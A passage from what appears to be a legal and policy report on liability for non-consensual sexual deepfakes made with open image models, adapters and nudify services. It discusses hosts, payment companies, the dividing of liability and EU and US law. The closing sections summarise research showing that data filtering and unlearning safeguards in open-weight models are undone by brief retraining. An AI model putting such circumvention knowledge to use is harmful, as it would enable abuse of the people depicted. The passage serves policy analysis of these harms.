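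But opening a compressed file always gives back the same picture, whereas most of the pictures a model can produce are new. Mai and colleagues suggest that the technical question is whether someone can recover a specific image from the weights. This is sometimes possible because models memorise some of their training pictures. It seems to be uncommon in large models, as one test of the 350,000 most-duplicated training pictures found only 109 near copies. Adapters may be different because people train them on a few pictures, and some researchers have partly reconstructed pictures of a person from an adapter's weights alone.

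Two courts have disagreed on a related copyright question. In Getty, the English judge held that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store Getty's photographs, while in GEMA, the Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics because prompts could make the models output them.

Even the Munich approach would not help Helen much. The hobbyist trained the adapter on photographs of her climbing, so any pictures someone might recover from it would be ordinary ones. The sexual picture exists only after a user combines the adapter with a base model and asks for it. The argument is much stronger for an adapter trained on actual CSAM, if investigators can show that it reproduces one of those images.

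A broader reading that treats any file capable of producing an illegal picture as that picture would go too far, because millions of people with an ordinary image model on their computers might then possess CSAM. Parliament also created separate offences for image generators, which suggests it did not think the existing law on images covered them. Legislators who want hosts to remove adapters would do better to require it explicitly.

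### Civitai's ban on real people

Until 2025 Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its site but allowed adapters that could make them, as long as the sample images were decent. Hawkins and colleagues called this a loophole. Hugging Face's policy was stricter and prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, but the researchers still found almost 200 adapters of real people there.

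In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people, though Ding and colleagues date the ban to April, when the site tightened other content rules. Kamachee and colleagues, citing the news site 404 Media, attribute the ban to new regulations and pressure from payment processors. 404 Media also reported that a card processor had cut Civitai off, and described the ban as a major blow to people making sexual deepfakes.

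Those people responded by saving over 5,000 of the models and uploading them to Hugging Face. This broke Hugging Face's rules as well, and some of the models showed celebrities who were minors in the source pictures. According to 404 Media, Hugging Face left some online for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them. Others stayed online after later rounds of removals.

Copying also happens without any organised campaign. Wang and colleagues found that 41% of the models they studied were copies one host had taken from another. The archive mentioned earlier still gave access to 997 models that Civitai had removed, 12% of its total. On the 4chan board, 98.7% of the sexual models users shared came through a single archive, and the original hosts had deleted 63% of that archive's models at least once.

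### Displacement and added difficulty

Critics of host liability see these figures as proof that removal only moves files from one site to another. Wang and colleagues report that most of the archive's new models in April 2025 appeared the day after Civitai tightened its rules. That looks more like archivists copying files in bulk than thousands of creators each deciding to move, but the files remained available either way.

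The figures also show that many of the models did not move, at least not to places where ordinary users would look. If Civitai held about 34,000 models of real people, the 5,000 uploaded to Hugging Face were roughly one in seven. A year later, Wang and colleagues counted only 935 across eight hosts, which might also reflect the ban. That is weak evidence, though, because they searched by keyword and would have missed adapters whose listings gave only a person's name.

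Kamachee and colleagues call the critics' position the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reply that added difficulty reduces harm even when determined people can get round it. They draw a comparison with piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is imperfect because someone who cannot find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants a sexual picture of Helen has no lawful substitute. He may give up or turn to a nudify app that needs no adapter. Teenagers, whom Kamachee and colleagues consider especially likely to give up, are probably more likely to use such an app in the first place.

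Nobody appears to have measured whether people made fewer abusive images after Civitai's ban. But the evidence on copying suggests that hosts achieve more by refusing a file than by deleting it later, because people who have already downloaded it can share it again. It also suggests that applying a rule to one host will do much less than applying it to all of them.

### Payment companies

Civitai changed its policy under pressure from companies that had no legal duty to Helen or anyone else in the pictures. Pornhub came under similar pressure in December 2020, when Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments there after reports of abuse videos. Within days the site removed the millions of videos that unverified users had uploaded. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to search for sellers of deepfake tools and refuse to serve them,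 according to Ding and colleagues.

American law gives victims few ways to force them to do this. In 2022 a federal judge in California let a woman who had appeared in a Pornhub video as a child pursue a claim that Visa knowingly helped the site's owner profit from such material. But a payment company can now cite *Taamneh* and *Cox*, since it also provides a general service. If AB 621 survives a challenge, it will give victims a stronger claim, because a company that has received evidence about a particular nudify site can no longer describe its service as general.

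Pressure through payments works best against businesses that sell something. Many adapters are free, although some creators earn money from related work. Wang and colleagues found one commission business that had completed 914 orders for models, mostly of pornography and copyrighted characters. A nudify service can switch to cryptocurrency, though it probably loses some customers by doing so. Other suppliers can be as important as payment companies. Ding and colleagues cite an audit that found Amazon and Cloudflare provided services to 62 of 85 nudify websites. They also describe a deepfake site with over 650,000 users that closed in May 2025 after a supplier cut it off.

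The strongest reason for caution is that payment companies make crude decisions about what people may publish. In July 2025, pressure from payment companies led itch.io, an online shop for independent games, to hide all its adult games from search, including lawful ones. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to give users reasons for removals and requires larger platforms to handle complaints too. Someone who loses a lawful business because a card company objects often has no comparable right.

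### The hosts' and creators' side

Hosts say they cannot inspect every model. Hugging Face carried over 1.2 million models when Hawkins and colleagues studied it, and most have nothing to do with pictures of people. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports that hosts mainly remove models after someone flags them. Some also block files that match a list of known abusive models, but this misses altered copies. Automatic screening may catch more, since *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes a way to test adapters without producing any images.

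Consent is harder to check than content. In four of the requests Ghosh and colleagues studied, the requester claimed the pictures showed himself or his spouse, and Civitai had no way to confirm it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring uploaders to provide evidence of consent. Civitai's complete ban avoids the need to check, but it excludes actors who license their likeness and people who want pictures of themselves.

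Small companies may leave a market rather than comply with heavy duties. In July 2025 Civitai blocked visitors from Britain, saying it could not bear the cost and legal risk of complying with the Online Safety Act. Removal deadlines can also lead platforms to take down lawful material. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith but not one that wrongly leaves an image up, so the safest response to a doubtful request is to remove the image. If lawmakers extended the same rule to models, a false complaint could lead a host to remove an artist's lawful model.

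Much of that burden would fall on creators, most of whom have no lawyer. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 Americans who make image models for their own interest, many of them models of anime characters or artistic styles. They generally supported rules against explicit harm but said they had no clear way to check that a model was safe. They were also unsure how to divide responsibility between themselves, the companies whose models they adapt and the people who use the results. The interviews provide little evidence about people who upload abusive adapters, but a strict rule would also affect creators like these.

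The objections are much stronger against a duty to inspect every upload than against a duty to act on a specific complaint. Hugging Face's delay of nearly five months cannot be blamed on the number of models it hosts if people had already told it which ones to remove. Helen's complaint would be simple to check because the listing gives her name. If it did not, the host would have to establish that the file imitates her, and Mai and colleagues warn that running a suspected model to find out could create new intimate pictures of the person complaining.

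A duty to act only after a complaint also depends on the victim knowing that the file exists, and Helen had no reason to look for the hobbyist's listing.

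## The case for dividing liability along the chain

A court can hold more than one party liable for a sexual image of a real person. The user requests the image, but may make it with a deployer's app that runs a fine-tuner's adapter on a developer's model, and another company may host the adapter. Supporters of divided liability think each party should be liable for a share of the harm, based on how much control it had, what it knew and what it gained.

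Dividing liability lets a court treat the user as the main wrongdoer without shielding the operator, and find the developer slightly careless without blaming it for everything. But the party with the most control is often not the one that knew or gained the most. The hobbyist knew whose face he was using, but he gave the adapter away. The developer had never heard of Helen, but it gained customers or reputation from the release, and only it could have filtered the training data. Dividing liability therefore requires deciding whether control, knowledge or gain matters most, and the published proposals disagree.

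### Control, intention and ability

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI product as a stack of layers, from the computers underneath to the records of what the system did, and proposes that whoever controls a layer should be liable when it fails. A contract naming one company as the owner of the finished system would not make that company responsible for layers it cannot control. This approach works well for an app without filters, since only the operator could have added them. It works less well for the adapter, because nothing in Helen's case failed. The base model drew a body and the adapter drew her face, as their makers had trained them to do.

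*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would set each party's share of responsibility by how far its intentions shaped the harmful output. If someone strips the safeguards from a model, the developer's share falls and the deployer's or user's rises. The proposal makes sense only if intention includes deliberate design choices, such as leaving sexual pictures in the training data, because otherwise a careless developer who never wanted the harm would bear no responsibility.

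The same article suggests borrowing from the American Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Each contributor would owe its share unless it proved otherwise. This would help Helen, who cannot show which design decision led to a particular picture, while the developer at least has its own records. Superfund itself is often harsher, because courts can make one polluter pay for the whole site unless it proves that the damage is divisible. But contributors may be harder to find in Helen's case, because she has only a picture to trace them from, while investigators at a toxic site usually know where to start looking.

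Leyi Zhang focuses on what fine-tuning does to a model. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, calls it "capability reconfiguration", because it changes what the model can do and how risky it is. A fine-tuner is therefore more than an ordinary user who draws on abilities the model already has. Zhang's framework has five elements:

- Responsibility follows the ability to control the model.
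- The fine-tuner's duty of care lasts through the whole process of fine-tuning.
- Liability for the training data is separate from liability for the model.
- The test for new abilities is objective: what the fine-tuner should have foreseen, whatever he actually expected.
- Fine-tuners must disclose risks and keep records.

These elements cover the hobbyist more easily than the English ban on image generators, which he probably did not break. He trained on Helen's photographs without permission, which is a data problem even if the adapter never produces anything sexual. Although he only guessed what strangers might do with the file, a court applying an objective test could ask whether he should have known. The duty to keep records is less promising, since someone who uploads adapters under a false name is unlikely to keep an honest log of them.

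Zhang thinks EU law has begun to move toward dividing liability along the chain by treating people who substantially modify a system as responsible for it. China's rules on generative AI contain general principles but, in Zhang's view, no specific way to attribute harm to a fine-tuner.

### Liability for what the fine-tuner added

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, and Matthias Holweg, who teaches operations management at Oxford, propose a rule that a court could in principle apply by experiment. They would keep a copy of the original model and run the same tests on it and on the modified version. If the original does not produce the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, the fine-tuner alone is liable. If it does, the original developer is liable. If the developer's model was already risky and the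 fine-tuner made it worse, both may be jointly and severally liable.

They illustrate the rule with a chatbot that assesses people for car insurance and discriminates against some of them. If the bias was in the base model, a fine-tuner or deployer who had to compensate the victims could recover the full amount from the original developer. If the bias appeared only after fine-tuning, the developer would owe nothing. They argue that without such a limit, everyone who contributed causally might be liable, even the electricity provider.

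The rule is fair when someone adds the ability to make sexual images to a model whose developer had filtered it out. Helen's case is harder, because the result depends on which output the testers look for.

| Output the testers look for | Base model alone | Base model with adapter | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sexual picture of Helen | No | Yes | Fine-tuner alone |
| A sexual picture of some real person | Possibly, if famous people were in the training data | Yes | Developer, perhaps with the fine-tuner |
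| A nude picture of anyone | Yes, if the developer did not filter | Yes | Developer |

The last row tests for something that is often lawful, so the first two rows are closer to the harm. But under the first row, a developer escapes liability just because Helen isn't famous. Neither file could have made the picture alone, which suggests that the developer and the fine-tuner should share liability if both were at fault.

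Hacker and Holweg accept, as an exception, that a developer may be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse, and they cite American and German cases about ordinary products. A company that released an unfiltered image model in 2024 could certainly foresee adapters of real people. Their comparison test and this exception therefore support opposite conclusions about this kind of adapter, and they do not say which should take priority. A later section discusses whether tests can measure added ability reliably enough for a court.

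One proposal is a voluntary repository where developers deposit the original versions of their models, which would make it easier to compare an adapted model with its original. If a developer had not deposited its model, the model would be presumed defective or the developer presumed at fault, and the developer would have to show that the original does not produce the output. It could show this confidentially to a neutral third party. The proposal's supporters acknowledge that the presumption would need new legislation. The repository would probably make more difference for closed models than for popular open ones, since people can usually find a copy of those.

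Hacker and Holweg also think knowledge should add to a party's duties. Germany's highest civil court held in 2013 that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same principle to anyone who runs or modifies a generative model. An operator who receives Helen's complaint would have to prevent further pictures of her, even if he had done nothing wrong before.

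### Which fine-tuners to regulate

Liability is mostly about paying for harm that has already happened, whereas Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, ask what duties regulators should impose before harm occurs. Their main difficulty is the number of models and developers involved. Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and those who modify models range from students to multinationals.

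Williams and colleagues consider three options: regulating the people who modify models, requiring the original developers to limit the risks of modification, and leaving the matter to voluntary guidance and a clearer statement of existing liability law. They recommend guidance now, together with some duties on original developers whenever governments regulate those developers. They would regulate modifiers directly only if a modification raises a risk to an unacceptable level or creates an unacceptable new risk, and if regulating the modifier as well as the developer would meaningfully reduce that risk.

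A duty to test adapters would be hard to enforce against hobbyists. Regulators cannot easily inspect thousands of anonymous people, and those who ignore the ban on using other people's photographs would probably ignore this duty too. However, regulating only the original developers would do nothing about models that are already public.

Williams and colleagues found verified examples of modifiers causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce", and thought this might be because it is hard to prove that a modification led to the harm. Evidence about image models has grown since then. A study that counted adapters of real people on Civitai showed how common the tools are, but it did not trace individual abusive pictures to particular adapters, so the difficulty of proof remains.

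### The EU's one-third rule

The EU has a simpler test for when somebody who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties. The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data, among other things. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, explains that a modifier also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much the original used, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²³ operations for most models. The Commission uses 10²³ as its rough dividing line for general-purpose models.

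The hobbyist comes nowhere near this. A good consumer graphics card performs roughly 40 trillion operations a second, and training an adapter might take an hour:

40 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², so he falls short by a factor of over 200,000. His card would have to run nonstop for about 26 years to reach that amount. An earlier draft set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10²², and he would have fallen short of a third of that by a factor of over 20,000.

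Computing power is therefore a poor measure of harm. A company that spends a third of the original training effort on teaching a model to draw buildings more accurately probably becomes a provider, while a man who teaches it Helen's face in an hour does not. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, yet most of the cheap improvements studied raised performance as much as a fivefold increase in training would have. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI for cyberattacks, notes that software built around a model uses no training compute, so its maker does not become a provider under the rule. The same applies to the maker of a nudify app that puts a simple interface on an unmodified image editor.

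Orrick infers from the guidelines that, below the threshold, the original provider stays responsible for keeping the modified model in compliance with the Act, even though modifiers have no legal duty to tell the provider what they changed. An exception may apply if the modifier markets the model under its own name. An open-weight developer with thousands of unknown modifiers would find this responsibility almost impossible to carry out.

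The rule's defenders can say that it only decides who must do the paperwork for a general-purpose model, and that a clear number saves thousands of small firms from guessing. It does not exempt anyone from the EU's new ban on nudify systems. The gap would matter more if courts borrowed the number to decide who pays victims. Hacker and Holweg want "substantial modification" to mean the same thing in the AI Act and the EU's product liability directive, so a bad test in one would also apply in the other.

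They would keep the threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of who could suffer if the modified model went wrong. It draws on an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and how easily they would be noticed. If the review finds a major new risk, the modifier becomes a provider, however little computing power the modification took. In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports that name people, and the model then falsely accuses someone of a crime. They count this as a substantial modification because the personal data in the reports made such an error foreseeable.

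Photographs of Helen carry a similar risk, so an adapter of her face would probably count as well. An adapter that an actor makes of himself would probably also count, unless the review considers consent. Being classed as a provider would require the hobbyist to carry out documentation and testing, but would not in itself compensate Helen. The product liability directive probably does not cover him, so she would have to sue him under national law.

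### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the US Senate, a bill that would let people harmed by AI systems sue developers and deployers in federal court. It counts damage to reputation and emotional distress as harm, so Helen would not need a diagnosed illness. Its definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses a system for personal purposes, so the man from the climbing gym would be a deployer. If he intentionally misused the system contrary to its intended use, he would be liable as if he had developed it.

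Under the bill, a deployer who substantially modifies a system also takes on a developer's liability, and the original developer is not strictly liable for harm caused by the modification alone. But the bill excludes changes that the developer authorised or reasonably anticipated. Any company releasing an open image model today can anticipate that people will use it to make adapters of real people and nudify apps. On that reading, the developer would lose its defence, which helps Helen. The fine-tuner might also escape this rule, although Helen could argue that the adapter is itself an AI system that he developed.

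The bill is less helpful when defendants are missing. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer can be liable in its place and can seek the money back later. The bill has no matching rule that makes a developer liable for a missing deployer, though in the nudify business it is usually the deployer who disappears. Where both contributed to the harm, each may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally means that each owes the whole amount, so judges would have to decide whether the phrase lets Helen collect more from either defendant than that defendant's own share.

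The bill has made little progress. Two more senators signed on in March 2026, but as of June the legislation tracker wtfvote.us (*AI LEAD Act*) still listed its last action as referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on another draft, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their AI agents cause harm. Agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, so the draft probably would not cover an ordinary image generator.

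### Who pays for the missing defendants

After a jury divides the fault, the victim still has to collect the money. Suppose the app needed only one photograph of Helen, so nobody trained an adapter, and the operator had downloaded its model from a host that ignored complaints about it. A jury awards Helen $1,000,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the user, 25% to the operator, 10% to the developer and 5% to the host. The user has no money and the operator has vanished.

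| Rule | Developer pays | Host pays | Helen receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $1,000,000 | Up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 in total |
| Court reallocates the missing shares | About $667,000 | About $333,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the last row, the developer and host split the whole award two to one, in proportion to their fault. Under joint and several liability, Helen can collect everything from whichever company is easier to sue. If she chooses the host, it can claim a contribution from the developer. If a court limited that contribution to the developer's original 10%, the host would be left paying $900,000 for 5% of the fault.

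Companies can cite *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987) against making one party pay for another's share of the fault. A woman was hurt when her fiancé drove into the back of her car on a theme-park ride. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney, and Florida's Supreme Court upheld a judgment making Disney pay 86% of her losses. A small model host facing that risk might close or refuse to host any model that can generate images of people.

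But if each defendant pays only its own share, Helen bears the missing ones. She would lose $850,000 despite not being at fault, whereas the woman in the Disney case was partly to blame. When both companies were careless, reallocation seems a reasonable compromise, since Helen recovers in full and her choice of defendant doesn't decide which company loses most. The host still pays far more than its share of the fault, though.

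Another difficulty is that a careless company could benefit from the severity of abuse it should have tried to prevent. The worse the user behaves, the more fault a jury will assign to him, and the less the company owes if each party pays only its own share. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of American law, anyone who failed to protect a victim from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong is also liable for the wrongdoer's share. The developer in the example would then owe at least $700,000, its own 10% and the user's 60%, if a court found that it had a duty to guard against this kind of abuse.

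American states have different rules. Massachusetts keeps traditional joint and several liability, so Helen could collect the full million there. Florida has since abandoned the rule it applied to Disney, so she would generally get $150,000 there in a negligence case. Texas normally makes a defendant liable for the whole amount only if its share of the fault exceeds 50%, so she would get $150,000 there too.

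Under a 1986 ballot measure, defendants in California are jointly liable for economic losses, such as therapy bills and lost earnings, but each pays only its own share of non-economic losses, such as humiliation and distress. If $200,000 of Helen's award were economic, she could collect all of that, plus 15% of the remaining $800,000, for a total of $320,000. The rule is particularly unfavourable to victims of sexual images because most of the harm they suffer is humiliation and distress. The main lawsuits against xAI and Stability AI are in California, although the judges may have to apply other states' law to some of the plaintiffs.

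All of this assumes that a jury can set the percentages. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that users and AI systems shape each other's contributions so closely that separating them is very difficult, perhaps impossible. This is less of a problem for Helen's picture than for a long collaboration with a chatbot, because the customer uploaded one photograph and the app did the rest. Juries also assign percentages when nobody could physically separate the causes, such as in a collision between two careless drivers, because they judge blame as well as causation.

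The objection does show how much can depend on a rough judgment. If the jury had given the host 10% instead of 5%, taking the difference from the user, the host's bill under reallocation would have risen from about $333,000 to $500,000. Juries have no formula for finding the right figure, and a company cannot easily insure against a percentage it can't predict. Joint and several liability at least lets Helen collect her money before the companies argue about their shares.

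### Licences and indemnities

Companies can try to divide some of the liability in advance by contract. A licence can forbid abusive uses, and an indemnity can commit one party to covering another's losses. Orrick advises model providers to require business customers to report any fine-tuning, allow audits, supply documentation and pay regulatory fines caused by their own breaches. These terms are realistic when a company licenses its model to an identifiable customer for a fee.

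Indemnity agreements do not bind Helen, who did not sign them. If an app operator has promised to indemnify the developer, she can still sue the developer, which then has to recover the money from the operator. If the operator has vanished, the developer cannot recover it, so the indemnity fails when the developer most needs it.

Open release weakens contracts further. The hobbyist may have accepted the developer's licence when he downloaded the model, or he may have taken a copy from a site that never showed it to him. The man from the climbing gym accepted only the app's terms, if any. Some licences, including the one that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022, require anyone who passes the model on to attach the same restrictions, but if one person leaves them out, the chain of contracts breaks. A developer that discovers a breach must find out who was responsible, prove what he did on his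 own computer and pay for a lawsuit that will probably earn it nothing. It might also claim copyright infringement, but courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

A developer that adds Orrick's stricter terms to an open release may lose the AI Act's open-source exemptions, which require a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission allows specific safety restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on sexual images of real people seems to qualify, but a duty to report every adapter or submit to audits might not.

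The AI LEAD Act would also make a term in a contract between a developer and a deployer unenforceable if it waives a right or "unreasonably limits liability" for the harms the Act covers. A small app company could then resist a clause that pushed the whole cost of a defective model onto it. The bill does not specify whether an ordinary indemnity between two large companies would count as unreasonable.

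Licences would be more useful to Helen if she could enforce them. English law lets an outsider enforce a contract term meant to benefit a class of people she belongs to, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend outsiders to enforce it. A developer could write a licence that gives anyone shown in an image it forbids the right to sue the person who broke the terms. This would place little burden on the developer, although Helen would still have to find that person.

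## Can the developer of an open-weight model prevent the abuse?

Arguments for making the developer pay usually assume that it could have reduced the abuse before release, since it can do very little afterwards. Some researchers have found that precautions before release make a large difference, and others that a short period of further training undoes them, but these studies mostly measure different things.

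### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI published the first Stable Diffusion models, known as 1.x, between August and October 2022. Their training images came from LAION-5B, a public collection of web images and captions that included a lot of sexual material. In December 2023 a researcher reported that the collection also contained CSAM, and its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024. Stability supplied a filter that blocked sexual output, but people who ran the model themselves could switch it off.

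Version 2, released in November 2022, was filtered. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended the filter by telling users, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model". A model that has learned from both can combine them, even if none of its training pictures shows abuse. In July 2023 Stability released SDXL without disclosing whether its training data contained sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the data did contain them. They also compared how people on Civitai had used the three generations.

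| | 1.x | 2.x (filtered) | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models for every 100 others | 49 | 20 | 69 |
| Search results for three sexual terms | At least 179,345 | 128 | At least 300,000 |

The first and last rows overstate the filter's effect, because most of the drop in sexual models came from hardly anybody building anything on version 2. Based on the middle row, people had made about 76,000 non-sexual models from version 1 and only about 930 from version 2. Sexual models were about 200 times rarer for version 2, but other models were about 80 times rarer too. Relative to other models, sexual models were therefore about 2.5 times less common.

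The filter may explain some of the unpopularity, since Reddit users complained that version 2 was useless for sexual images. But Stability also replaced the text encoder, the component that turns a written request into numbers the image model can use. Mostaque said the old encoder, made by OpenAI, recognised many celebrities and artists that the new one did not. Users found that naming an artist no longer produced that artist's style, so people who wanted fantasy illustrations also had a reason to stay with version 1. The new encoder may also have reduced abuse of celebrities, separately from the filter. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in design and users' preferences may have contributed.

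The counts are indirect evidence about abuse because they include models for drawing fictional characters and consenting adults. More importantly, they do not show whether total abuse fell, since version 1 was still available.

Announcing a filter does not guarantee that it will prevent abuse, either. Alibaba's technical report on its open video model Wan 2.1 has a single sentence about filtering sexual content out of the training data. Yet Wan accounted for 40% of the search results for open video models in three sexual forums on Reddit, compared with 16% in three general ones. Alibaba has not explained how it filtered the data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter was weak or users trained the model to make sexual content afterward.

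### Filtering under controlled conditions

To isolate the effect of the training data, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image model several times, changing only the training pictures. A classifier labelled each training picture safe or unsafe, with "unsafe" covering nine categories, including nudity, violence and weapons. Each model then produced 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from requests designed to elicit unsafe content.

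| Unsafe share of the training pictures | Unsafe share of the output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

About 1% of the pictures generated from the 1,000 ordinary requests were unsafe, however much unsafe material was in the training data. The filter therefore matters mainly when somebody is trying to get such pictures. It reduced nudity more than the totals suggest. Removing the unsafe pictures, which made up 1.2% of the original data, cut the share of output classed as nudity by about 40%, from 4.5% to 2.7%.

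The proportion of unsafe pictures in the training data affected unsafe output more than their number did. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of eight million and 26.2% in a collection of one million. A developer therefore cannot justify a weak filter by saying that its dataset is too large for filtering to matter.

Even the model trained on no unsafe images produced many when prompted for them. Friedrich and colleagues attribute part of this to the text encoder, which had learned from its own web data. When they used an encoder trained to suppress unsafe concepts, the share of unsafe images fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. Developers often use a text encoder made by someone else, so a developer that filters only its training images has left out an available precaution, which is to choose a safer encoder.

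The team measured no loss of image quality from filtering, but the training pictures came from other image generators, and filtering photographs from the web might reduce quality. Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux models and supplied computing power for the study. The classifiers did not judge whether any picture was illegal, so the 16.6% is not a rate of abuse.

The team continued training the fully filtered model on about 3,100 attractive pictures, none of them classed as unsafe. Its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, perhaps because the extra training made its pictures more realistic in general. A fine-tuner could therefore weaken the developer's protection by accident. The team did not test the effect of deliberately training the model on harmful pictures.

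### Filtering against someone who wants the images

A determined abuser is harder to stop, and researchers cannot lawfully test defences with abusive images. Child-protection organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of any training set that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow this advice. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by removing children from the training data and measuring how easily the resulting model could still draw a child wearing glasses, with the glasses as a harmless substitute for sexual content.

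They first compared more than 20 ways to automatically find pictures that show children. The best found 93.9% of these pictures but also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. In a collection of two billion pictures, 7% of them showing children, a detector with the same accuracy would miss about 8.5 million pictures of children.

The team then measured difficulty by the number of attempts needed. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

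1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With the filtered models, the team needed 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success when it used the smaller of two training sets, and nine when it used the larger. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22% per attempt. The filter had some effect, since raters thought the children in the pictures looked seven to eight years older than those from the unfiltered models. But it is little obstacle to someone who can make 12 attempts.

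After a little further training, the filtered model needed one more attempt than the unfiltered model on the smaller dataset and no more on the larger one. Filtering made no measurable difference when the team adapted the models to draw particular children.

Creţu and colleagues also tested what would happen if a filter missed nothing. They used a Pokémon character invented after Stability trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model could not have seen it. At first they could not get any pictures of the character. After further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

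The filter had side effects too, mostly on subjects related to children. A filtered model trained on one of the datasets had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and its pictures of mothers showed older women. Overall quality scores mostly did not change significantly. This agrees with what Friedrich and colleagues found, but an average score can hide a large drop in quality for the few people who need a particular subject.

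"No protection" depends on a strict definition of security. Creţu and colleagues say that adapting a secure open-weight model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. No open image model comes close to meeting that standard, and perhaps none ever will. But courts usually ask whether a precaution was reasonable, not whether it was impossible to defeat. A door lock, for example, may be a reasonable precaution even if a burglar can break it in ten minutes.

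### Models that resist retraining

Developers can also try to remove an ability after training, which researchers call unlearning. Mostaque said it was hard to remove content from a trained model and much easier to add it. Some newer methods try to make the removal last by training the model so that later attempts to reteach it the unwanted material work poorly.

Estimates of how long safeguards withstand harmful retraining depend on who measures them. Researchers count steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after the model has seen a few examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that harmful retraining undoes ordinary safeguards within dozens of steps. Inventors of more resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands of examples or more. When other researchers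 tested such methods, the best lasted only several hundred steps, and the longer-lasting ones tended to damage the model's general abilities.

Most of this evidence concerns language models. For image models, Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method called GIFT, which resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images while still letting the model learn harmless ones. Two of GIFT's inventors also worked on the child-filtering experiment, so they know how easily such protections can fail. But the figure is the inventors' own, and independent testers have usually found protections weaker than their inventors reported.

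Casper and colleagues point out that running thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the number of steps may not be much of an obstacle. They think it unclear whether the difficulty of obtaining suitable training data would slow abusers down. It would not for adult nudity, but it might for CSAM, because even possessing the data is a serious crime. However, the child-filtering experiment suggests that ordinary pictures of children may be enough.

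Filtering can be more durable than this for some language models. The survey reports that removing text about whole fields of science has made models harder to retrain, but removing simpler things such as toxic language has not. Nudity probably belongs with the simpler things, because it is a common subject that a model can learn from ordinary pictures.

### Who the barrier stops

These results are compatible if a filter makes abuse more difficult, but not very difficult. The people in Helen's case vary widely in how much difficulty they would put up with.

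Suppose the developer had removed every sexual picture from its training data. The hobbyist's adapter would still draw Helen's face, but he trained it on photographs of her climbing, which would teach the model nothing about nudity. The man from the climbing gym could not get a sexual picture from the model and the adapter alone. He would have to find a third file, made by somebody else, that added the missing ability, and combine it with the other two. He might well give up.

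But one skilled person can train the missing ability into the model and upload the result, and then nobody else needs the skill. The 186 sexual models made from version 2 show that some people did this even while version 1 was available. So a filter's value depends partly on whether model hosts refuse such files, as Civitai now refuses models of real people. If they do, most users still need the skill.

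Customers of a nudify service do not have to adapt a model themselves, and an operator who expects thousands of paying customers will not be put off by spending an hour and tens of dollars on the work. Filtering the base model protects fewer people than the laboratory results on casual use suggest if most victims are harmed through such services, but more if teenagers experimenting at home account for a large share. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of these shares.

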